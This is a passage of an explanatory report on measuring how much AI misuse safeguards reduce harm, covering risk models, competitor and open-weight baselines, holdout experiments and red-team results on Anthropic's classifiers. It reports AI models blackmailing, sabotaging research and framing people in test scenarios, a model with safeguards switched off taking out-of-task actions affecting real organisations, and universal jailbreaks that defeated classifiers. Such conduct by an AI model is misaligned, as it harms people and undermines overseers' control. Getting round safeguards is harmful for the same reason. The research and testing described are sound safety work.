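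The policy limits how the company can use this reasoning. Anthropic lists some protections it plans to maintain regardless of its rivals, including classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on its rivals' risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with their models and explain how their risk affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a clear lead, and to match its competitors' safety measures if all of them have strong ones.

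One objection is that the comparison can lead every company to undervalue safeguards. Suppose two companies have equally capable, unprotected models, and attackers do 100 units of harm through each. If one company adds the classifier, 90 percent of its attackers move to the other model, total harm falls from 200 to 190, and the company concludes that the classifier prevents only 10 units. The other company would reach the same conclusion about its own classifier. But if both companies add one and attackers have nowhere else to go, they prevent all 200 units. Google DeepMind noted in its September 2025 framework that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

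Meta's 2025 framework had a similar difficulty. A model reached the framework's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. When two companies offer equally capable models, neither meets this condition, because attackers could use the other. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five employers' mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each employer could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

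The companies' argument also depends on facts they may not have. A company would need to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work, including any that outsiders can't observe. It is hard for a company to judge even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model required them.

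Weakening a safeguard could increase misuse even if attackers had perfect information, because they may combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither could do alone. Williams and colleagues note that attackers may not know which model is most dangerous, or may find it hard to switch. Some will keep using the well-known model they already have, and will do more harm if its safeguards become weaker.

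For loss of control, the argument depends on how high the risk already is. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the second raises the total from 1 to 1.99 percent, so it adds nearly its full risk. An example from the discussion of the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* has three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is 99.2 percent, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96 percent. Each could truthfully say that it adds just 3.2 points, so a small marginal risk can be a sign that the total is intolerable.

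European transport regulators keep standards up by comparing new systems with existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the GAMAB rule (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the state of the art. Competitor clauses in AI can instead let the least careful company set the standard.

An estimate of what one safeguard achieves should account for rivals' models, because attackers can use them. A limit on acceptable risk needs a fixed baseline, or it will loosen as the world becomes more dangerous. Companies can report risk both ways. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, welcomes the assessment's coverage of both absolute risk and the marginal risk given everyone else's models.

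### How long the benefit lasts

A safeguard on a leading closed model can lose much of its value when an open-weight model catches up. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor private copies or ban the people who use them, and users can often remove a model's refusal training. Many users don't need to, because the model doesn't refuse in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received.

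*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July of that year, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organizations used different tests and models, so the later figure does not mean that the gap has widened again.

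AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker might face.

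Suppose the classifier protects a new closed model, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months. The classifier prevents 65 units of harm a month for the first six months (the middle row of the table) and 10 after that (the bottom row), for a total of 450 units over the year. An analyst who assumed that the first month's benefit would last all year would estimate 780.

Delay has value of its own if defenders use the time to prepare, as AISI expects. Security teams with access to the strongest closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. For some attacks, such tools are already available. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A classifier that stops a closed model from doing the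 same would probably prevent little harm.

These lags apply only to cybersecurity. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on a broader index of capabilities between January and May 2026. AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities, so an analyst can't assume that a safeguard against biological weapons also has about half a year.

### Which harm and which investment

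How much a rival's model matters also depends on the harm. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot was not looking for a dangerous model, so they will not search for another one if a safeguard prevents the bad advice. In the formula, m is close to zero, and the safeguard keeps nearly all its value however careless the competitors are. These harms grow with the number of people exposed, so a company that copies a rival's weak safeguards adds its own users to that number.

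The analyst should state the change in absolute units, such as deaths or dollars, and name a specific harm, because a safeguard that prevents a lot of ransomware may do nothing about espionage by a government with its own models.

The investment also needs to be defined precisely. "The classifier" could mean the copy on one model, which loses most of its value once an open-weight model catches up. It could also mean a programme that puts an improved classifier on every new model, so that the newest capabilities always have some protection. The programme costs more but may remove far more risk.

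The most useful unit is one the buyer can accept or refuse, such as adding two people to a team of forty. For a grant, the comparison also has to include what other funders would have done without it.

Who makes the estimate also matters. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safeguards and underestimate their competitors'. Both errors make it easier to justify cutting protection.

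A complete question about how much an investment reduces risk specifies the investment and its cost, the safeguards already in place, one harm in absolute units, the period, what would happen without the investment (including which other AI models people could use), and who will measure the change. The company with $4 million might ask how much a better classifier on its newest model, added to the existing refusal training and account bans, would reduce the money stolen through ransomware attacks on small businesses over the next twelve months. It would compare this with keeping the present classifier, assume in both cases that attackers can use rival models and any open-weight models released during the year, and have an outside auditor make the estimate with access to its logs.

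## Building a risk model that can be run with and without a safeguard

A test might show that attackers need six weeks to get around a company's new classifier. To work out how much harm that delay prevents, the company also has to estimate how many people would attack, how long they would keep trying, and how much damage a successful attack would do. A risk model combines these quantities into an estimate of expected harm. If the safeguard is one of the model's inputs, an analyst can run the model with and without the safeguard, keep everything else the same, and subtract one result from the other.

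### Attempts, time and delay

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model for an AI assistant that people use through a company's servers. The model covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

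| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | How common it is for an attempt to last for time t | Threat experts |
| p(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting for time t succeeds | Threat experts, using tests of what the assistant can do |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with an unprotected assistant | Threat experts, using the same tests |
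| E(r) | Extra time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | A red team, people paid to attack the system as a test |

Expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers who give up early and those who persist. The analyst calculates R once for each of three success curves: p_none(t) if the company releases no assistant, p_pre(t) if it releases one without safeguards, and p_post(t) if it releases one with them.

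The safeguards work by costing attackers time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With an unprotected assistant, an attacker needs time r/Q to get r requests answered. With safeguards, the attacker needs extra time E(r) to reach the same chance of success. Clymer and colleagues measure account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to probe the other safeguards. A second team works out how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the first team's totals whenever a ban would have occurred. The model treats refusals, classifiers and bans all as delay. UK AISI, where three of the researchers worked, describes the model as the link between safeguard tests and overall risk.

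The model's output is R(post) − R(none), the harm that the assistant still adds despite its safeguards. A developer can compare this with a limit on acceptable risk. Someone deciding whether to pay for the safeguards needs a different subtraction:

R(pre) − R(post) = a × D × ∫ [p_pre(t) − p_post(t)] f(t) dt

The paper's equation for R(none) appears to contain an error. It uses p_pre, although the paper defines p_none for this case. With the equation as printed, the output would be R(post) − R(pre), which is negative for any safeguard that works.

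Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, half lasting four weeks and half lasting twelve, and the safeguards delay every attacker by six weeks.

| Assistant | Success in 4 weeks | Success in 12 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| Unprotected | 1% | 4% | 0.25 |
| Protected | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.08 |

An attacker with twelve weeks spends six getting past the safeguards. That leaves six weeks to use the assistant, so the attacker has the same chance of succeeding as someone who spends six weeks with an unprotected assistant, which we assume is 1.5 percent. An attacker with only four weeks runs out of time before getting past the safeguards and does no better than someone with no assistant.

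The safeguards prevent 0.17 expected successes a year (0.25 − 0.08), or about one every six years. If each success does $1 billion of damage, they prevent $170 million of expected damage a year. The protected assistant still adds 0.05 expected successes a year (0.08 − 0.03). A company that publishes only this 0.05 figure does not show what its safeguards achieved, because a barely dangerous assistant without safeguards could also add 0.05.

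The same model can include measures outside the assistant. Clymer and colleagues treat better public defences as lowering D or the chance of success. Halving the damage per success would prevent $125 million in damage a year without the assistant's safeguards, but only $40 million with them.

### Assumptions and the safety case

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false. Their model assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it doesn't count the risk a safeguard removes by deterring people from starting. It treats attempts as independent, although an attacker who finds a way past the safeguards can publish it. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards.

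The paper uses the model in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The main claim of the safety case is that the assistant does not raise risk above a chosen threshold. To support this claim, the developer argues that the red team is at least as skilled and motivated as real novices and makes similar requests, and that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. The developer also promises to keep testing after release and to correct any dangerous weakness within a month.

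To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards for every request. With their example inputs, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. A month would be too long for harms that someone could cause within days.

A safety case can rely on pessimistic assumptions, since it only has to show that the remaining risk is no higher than some limit. A buyer who uses the same assumptions to value a safeguard may underestimate or overestimate how much it reduces risk. An unusually skilled red team makes the delay look too short, so the reduction is understated. Overestimating the number of attempts raises R(pre) more than R(post), so the reduction is overstated. The buyer should use best estimates, with a range around each.

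### Estimating each step of an attack

Clymer and colleagues put everything an attacker does into one success curve. SaferAI breaks an attack into steps, so that evidence about a particular skill can inform a particular probability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, expected annual harm is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is itself a product:

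P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given step 2) × …

The analyst first fills in each factor for the pre-AI baseline. Estimating how AI changes the factors is harder, because no data connect an AI system's test scores to the success of real attacks. SaferAI therefore chose two sets of test tasks as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts then estimated each factor, assuming that a given task was the hardest an attacker's AI could solve.

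*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity specialists each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, or about 50 estimates per person. Each estimate included a best guess, a low and a high value, and the specialist's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The specialists then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. According to SaferAI's forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five specialists.

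SaferAI used Monte Carlo simulation to combine the estimates. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the annual damage. Repeating this thousands of times would produce a distribution of damage rather than a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the estimated damage, most of all for phishing by amateurs. An AI system that could solve every task in both sets increased it further. Estimated damage fell below the baseline for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. SaferAI attributes this partly to Claude's prediction that current AI tools would hinder such attackers, and partly to Claude's ranges being narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages.

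The one scenario that both Claude and specialists estimated gives reason to doubt the results for the other eight. Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 percent lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the specialists' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. SaferAI advises against using the figures for decisions without further validation, and had not yet compared them with real incidents when it wrote the forum post.

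The published models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, so they cannot yet be used to estimate a safeguard's effect. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year without AI, succeed 2 percent of the time, and do $500,000 of damage per success, which totals $10 million. With AI, there are 120 groups, which each make 15 attempts and succeed 3 percent of the time. No factor rises by more than half, but total damage rises to $27 million. If a safeguard leaves only 40 percent of attackers with access, and the rest go back to working without AI, expected damage is $10 million + 0.4 × $17 million, or $16.8 million, so the safeguard prevents $10.2 million of damage a year.

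Breaking an attack into steps can also show where protection would help most. When every step is necessary, halving the chance of success at an easy step reduces the attack's overall chance of success as much as halving it at a hard one, so the steps where attackers fail most often are not necessarily the best ones to protect. An AI safeguard can usually remove only the help that the AI provides, so it is most valuable at the steps where AI helps most.

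### Bayesian networks

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every variable is a node and arrows run from each variable to those it influences. Each node has probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When an analyst enters new evidence, such as a higher test score, the probabilities elsewhere in the network change.

The arrows matter because the steps of an attack are rarely independent. Suppose an attack has two steps, and attackers complete each step half of the time. If the steps are independent, a quarter of attacks succeed. But if half of the attackers are skilled and complete each step 90 percent of the time, while the others complete each step only 10 percent of the time, then 41 percent of attacks succeed. A network can represent this dependence with a node for skill that points to both steps.

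A network can also represent the difference between observing that a safeguard is present and deciding to install one. Companies tend to protect their most dangerous models most, so the presence of a safeguard is evidence that a model is dangerous. To estimate the effect of installing one, the analyst has to set the safeguard's node to "on" or "off" and cut the arrows leading into it, so that the setting doesn't change the network's estimate of how dangerous the model itself is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the mathematics for this kind of intervention.

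Larger networks can represent more of these connections, but each connection needs its own probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using networks with many variables to set limits on AI risk, and calls their use in AI risk management "underexplored". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. They warn that large networks require a lot of computation and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates for them.

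SaferAI kept its own networks simple. It treated the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, though a more profitable crime would presumably attract more criminals, and it held defences constant as AI improves. A critic commenting on SaferAI's forum post argued that these omissions could matter more than anything the experts estimated. The critic would rather ask experts directly for the total annual damage, since they could mentally account for how attackers and defenders would react.

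SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who answer a broad one may each have a different scenario in mind. It conceded that combining the narrow answers might lose any gain in accuracy, and hopes to check the result against direct estimates. Experience with nuclear power gives some support for building the detailed model anyway. Critics attacked the probabilities in the US government's 1975 study of reactor accidents, but it also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the failures regulators had focused on. Such events led to the Three Mile Island accident four years later.

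A detailed model also lets the analyst run both versions, with and without the safeguard, on each random draw and subtract the results. A draw with many attackers raises expected harm in both runs, so much of the uncertainty about the total cancels out in the subtraction. If experts instead estimated total damage directly, once with the safeguard and once without, the two estimates could easily differ by more than the safeguard's effect just because experts' guesses vary.

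### A 2026 model with access controls

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) extends SaferAI's approach to compare ways of releasing a model. It multiplies the extra harm from AI by an "exposure scalar", which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's servers. The scalar is lower if only vetted customers can do so, and may exceed 1 if anyone can download the model. Restricting access so that the scalar falls from 1 to s removes a share 1 − s of this extra harm.

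Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026. They estimate that public access to AI with this model's hacking ability would add $67.9 billion of cybercrime damage a year. To bring the added damage below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level. This figure is a target for access controls and doesn't show that any existing controls meet it. All the inputs, including the scalars, are the researchers' own assumptions.

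The result depends on some of these assumptions. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The extra damage is proportional to this estimate, so the interval alone implies a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If better defences cancelled all the extra phishing and other mass-market crime, $18.25 billion of extra damage would remain. The extra damage from public access exceeds $1 billion in each of these cases, but whether the damage from access for vetted customers does too depends on which values are right.

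Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure for biological weapons because they consider the evidence too thin. Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does give one. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Righetti estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A safeguard's value would therefore depend on the number of deaths per epidemic as well as on how many attacks it stopped.

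### Which inputs the answer depends on

Clymer and colleagues call their risk model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and urge caution when a safety case depends on its details. A sensitivity analysis shows which details matter. The simplest kind changes one input at a time and records how much the result changes. The table shows this for the example with ten attempts and a six-week delay, where the safeguards reduce expected successes by 0.17 a year. The ranges are invented, and the row for delay assumes that an unprotected assistant gives a success rate of 0.4 percent after two weeks and 3 percent after ten weeks.

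| Input | Low value | High value | Reduction at low value | Reduction at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Delay | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Share of attempts lasting 12 weeks | 20% | 80% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Success rates with an unprotected assistant | Half | Double | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Success rates with no assistant | Half | Double | 0.17 | 0.17 |

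The number of attempts matters most here, but a red team can't measure it. It matters much less when choosing between two safeguards against the same kind of attack, because it multiplies both reductions equally. The success rates with no assistant hardly affect the reduction, although they change the harm that the protected assistant adds from 0.063 to 0.025 expected successes. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure how much risk a safeguard removes but unsure how much the assistant adds.

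Changing one input at a time does not show how errors combine. The reduction is 0.008 when attempts, delay and unprotected success rates are all at their low values, and about 2.3 when all three are at their high values. That is a nearly 300-fold range, while no single row of the table covers more than a 25-fold range. Both extremes are unlikely, and a Monte Carlo simulation estimates how likely they are.

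SaferAI fixed each of the four factors in turn and measured how much the simulated distribution of total damage shifted. All four contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not resolve it. The models leave out the possibility that testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, which would make the risk look too low in every scenario at once. SaferAI expects this source of error would outweigh all the others.

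The risk reduction also depends on how the delay varies among attackers, not just on its average. Suppose half of the attackers get past the safeguards immediately and the other half need twelve weeks. The average delay is still six weeks, but the safeguards reduce expected successes by 0.11 instead of 0.17, because half of the attackers lose no time.

These uncertainties need not change the company's decision. If a success does $1 billion of damage, even the lowest reduction, 0.008, prevents $8 million of expected damage a year, twice the classifier's $4 million cost. Other AI models could change the decision, because the curve p_none should describe attackers who use everything else available to them, and halving or doubling it does not account for a strong open-weight model. If such a model gave attackers a 0.8 percent chance of success in four weeks and 3 percent in twelve, the safeguards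 would remove only 0.06 expected successes. If it were as capable as the company's own assistant, the safeguards would remove none.

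## Testing a safeguard by withholding it

A risk model needs estimates of what attackers achieve with and without a working safeguard. The most direct way to get them is to keep a control group without the safeguard, as advertisers do when they withhold an advert from some people to measure its effect. But people in a safeguard's control group may get hurt, which is much worse than missing an advert.

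The table ranks five designs by how much they can reveal about harm in real use, with the most informative at the top.

| Design | What it can show | Who bears the harm of withholding | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed enforcement for a random sample | Effect on real harm while the delay lasts | Targets of the misuse, and bystanders | The harm is common, limited and mostly reversible |
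| Staggered release in random order | Effect on real harm until the last group is covered | People in the groups that wait | The company can't cover everyone at once, or doubts that the safeguard works |
| Removal in a test environment | Effect on test results | Nobody, if the test is sealed off | Nearly any harm, if containment is secure |
| Silent running | How often the safeguard would act, and on what | Nobody, if existing safeguards stay on | The safeguard is new and the trial is short |
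| Comparison of successive models | Whether behaviour changed overall | Nobody | Always, but it can't credit a single investment |

The ranking is a judgement, and it applies to harms that happen often enough to be counted. For the most severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, a company can't justify the top two designs, because the harm from one successful misuse in the control group could outweigh everything the company learned.

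### Delayed enforcement

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the closest existing practice. According to its *Integrity holdouts*, the company delays enforcement on a small subset of content that breaks its rules, then compares what happens with and without action. It uses the results to judge which of its investments against harmful content have the biggest impact. Meta never delays enforcement on severe violations like child exploitative imagery.

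The current limit on the delay is 28 days, according to a version marked as updated on 9 March 2026. The limit is seven days in an undated version from Meta that appears to be older. A longer delay can reveal slower effects, such as whether people who get away with one violation commit more, but it also leaves harmful content up for longer. Meta doesn't describe how it selects the content. The comparison is fair only if the selection is random, because moderators would otherwise tend to act first on the worst posts.

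An AI company could do something similar with accounts that its monitoring system flags for running scams. Suppose the system flags 10,000 accounts in a month. The company bans 9,500 of them at once and a randomly chosen 500 after seven days. During that week, the owners of the delayed accounts send an average of 40 scam messages each. The owners of the accounts banned at once still send an average of 15, because some of them open new accounts, which the company traces. Banning an account at once therefore prevents an average of 25 messages that week. If the company had counted only the messages from the delayed accounts, it would have estimated 40.

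This experiment harms the people who receive the extra 12,500 messages (500 × 25), none of whom agreed to take part. A smaller holdout would affect fewer people but might be too small to detect the effect. If the standard deviation is 200 messages per account, the expected t-statistic is about 2.7 with 500 delayed accounts, so the company would probably detect the effect. With 100 delayed accounts it is about 1.2, so the company would probably miss the effect, and people would still have received 2,500 extra messages.

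This design can't measure deterrence. Scammers who expect a quick ban may never open an account, and a small holdout they don't know about doesn't change that expectation. Ending all bans could therefore do more harm than the experiment measures.

Withholding a measure that nobody has yet is usually easier to defend than taking away one that already protects people. An internal Facebook note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a month-long trial of three ways to slow the spread of reshared posts in countries at risk of violence. The trial excluded the United States, applied the changes to 3 percent of users, and kept another 1 percent as a control group. The control group would see what everyone outside the trial saw, so they would lose nothing they already had.

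But the note also described the changes as having "proven effects" on misinformation and, for two of them, on inflammatory posts. Stronger evidence that the changes worked would weaken the case for making anyone wait for them. One employee pointed out that some of this evidence came only from American users, which is a good reason to run a local test. The people most at risk might not have been users, since inflammatory posts can lead to violence against people who never see them. Those victims would not appear in either group's data.

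### Staggered release

A company that can't give everyone a new safeguard at once can roll it out in random order. It might divide its users into ten regions and add the safeguard to one more region each week. In the fourth week, it would compare harm in the four regions that have the safeguard with harm in the six that don't. A new kind of scam that spread everywhere that week would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison much.

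Withholding a safeguard is easiest to justify when some people would have had to wait for it anyway. Introducing it to regions in random order then adds no delay on average, though it may stop the company from protecting the most vulnerable region first. The comparison ends once the last region has the safeguard, so it can't show whether attackers later make the safeguard less effective. It also has the same weaknesses as regional advertising experiments.

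Companies also stagger access to models, but rarely at random. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Approved organizations are less likely to misuse either product, so a low rate of misuse on Mythos would not show that Fable's safeguards are unnecessary.

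### Removal in a test environment

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran the same attacks in January 2025 against a model with and without classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block help with chemical weapons. The model refused 14 percent of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and more than 95 percent with them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed by 23.7 percent.

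Those attacks were fixed in advance, so they could not adapt to the classifiers as a human attacker would. The researchers also invited 405 people to attack a protected model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody found one that made the model answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But these people were attacking an earlier prototype that refused far more legitimate requests. The evidence of resistance to human attackers therefore came from a different system than the evidence that few legitimate requests are refused. The researchers also did not have a second group attack an unprotected model. Randomly assigning attackers to protected and unprotected versions would have measured how long the safeguard delays them, which a risk model needs as an input.

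One apparent success resulted from a software error that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error, so testers should attack the complete system that customers will use.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that generation of classifiers with three newer systems:

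- An exchange classifier judges each response together with the request that led to it.
- A two-stage cascade screens everything with a small classifier and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one.
- The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity.

Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

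| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Computing cost | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

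The production system's rate of vulnerabilities is 73 percent lower than the previous generation's, but testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the old rate, they would have found about 3.7. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a gap at least this large in the new system's favour would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. The true uncertainty is greater, because this calculation treats queries as independent, although one tester may send thousands of similar ones.

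Other things changed along with the classifiers. The previous generation protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Claude Opus 4, and the production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty terms for the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The counts also understate what the best attackers can do. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

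The refusal rates show why a company should measure an old safeguard again before comparing a new one with it. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues published, a cut of 87 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues' own figure for the previous generation is 0.073 percent, which makes the cut only 32 percent.

Any classifier can stop more attacks if it is allowed to refuse more legitimate requests. For some comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set each classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of a standard collection of ordinary conversations, then measured how many of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks got through. The best-performing combination was a probe and a small classifier, which tended to make different mistakes from each other.

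The clearest gain is that the production system needs about a twenty-ninth of the computing power the previous generation did, a figure that doesn't depend on how lucky the red team was. Even if the new system is no harder to break, a company could use it to protect more models for the same money.

Removing safeguards in a test harms nobody as long as nothing escapes from the test. In 2026 that condition failed several times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability in which AISI turned off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organizations. Because the safeguards were off in all 43 runs, the results can't show how many of the nine incidents the safeguards would have prevented.

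AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests afterwards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. Taking these precautions is part of the work of learning what a safeguard does.

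### Withholding part of a model's training

A company can't switch off training in a finished model, so to measure what a training method contributes, it has to train one version with the method and another without it. Nobody outside the company has to use the less safe version, so the main drawback is the extra training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4. The model was tested in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The original model did so 22 percent of the time.

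The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. They then tried examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, which achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much data.

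The test scores therefore made the advice training and the largest set of test-like scenarios look equally effective. But in separate audits, which covered a broader range of misbehaviour, training on scenarios resembling the test did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A fall from 22 to 1 percent on a test can thus come with little reduction in risk. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios can even be harmful, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

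A similar pattern appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

The researchers, who had produced the advice examples in six steps, also ran ablations, in which they removed one component at a time and measured what changed. Omitting the step that improved the users' questions raised the misalignment rate from about 1 percent to 2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Omitting the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, raised the rate to 19 percent. A team with limited time should therefore concentrate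 on the rewriting, at least if it keeps the other steps.

Another method was to train a model on documents about those principles and on stories of AIs behaving well, before its usual training in conversation. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses and could have erased the gain before any customer used the model. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how well these methods work as models get larger.

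### Silent running

A safeguard runs silently when it logs what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic throughout December 2025. Its probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries.

These figures show how much the safeguard would inconvenience ordinary users and how much computing power it would need, but not how much harm it would prevent. Many of the flagged requests may have been harmless, and attackers have no reason to change their methods while the safeguard isn't blocking anything.

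The company can learn more by comparing the log with what its existing safeguards did. If a silent classifier flags 1,000 requests and the existing safeguards block 900 of them, the classifier would add at most 100 blocks. Counting all 1,000 flags would overstate its contribution by a factor of at least ten.

Running a new safeguard silently takes no protection away from anyone as long as the existing safeguards stay on. But once the log shows that the new safeguard would stop serious attacks the others miss, the company knows about a danger and is choosing not to act. It can then switch the safeguard on for everyone or, if the harms are less serious, switch it on for most users and leave it silent for a random few. That random holdout makes silent running much like a ghost-ad experiment, so it can measure the safeguard's effect.

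### Comparing successive models

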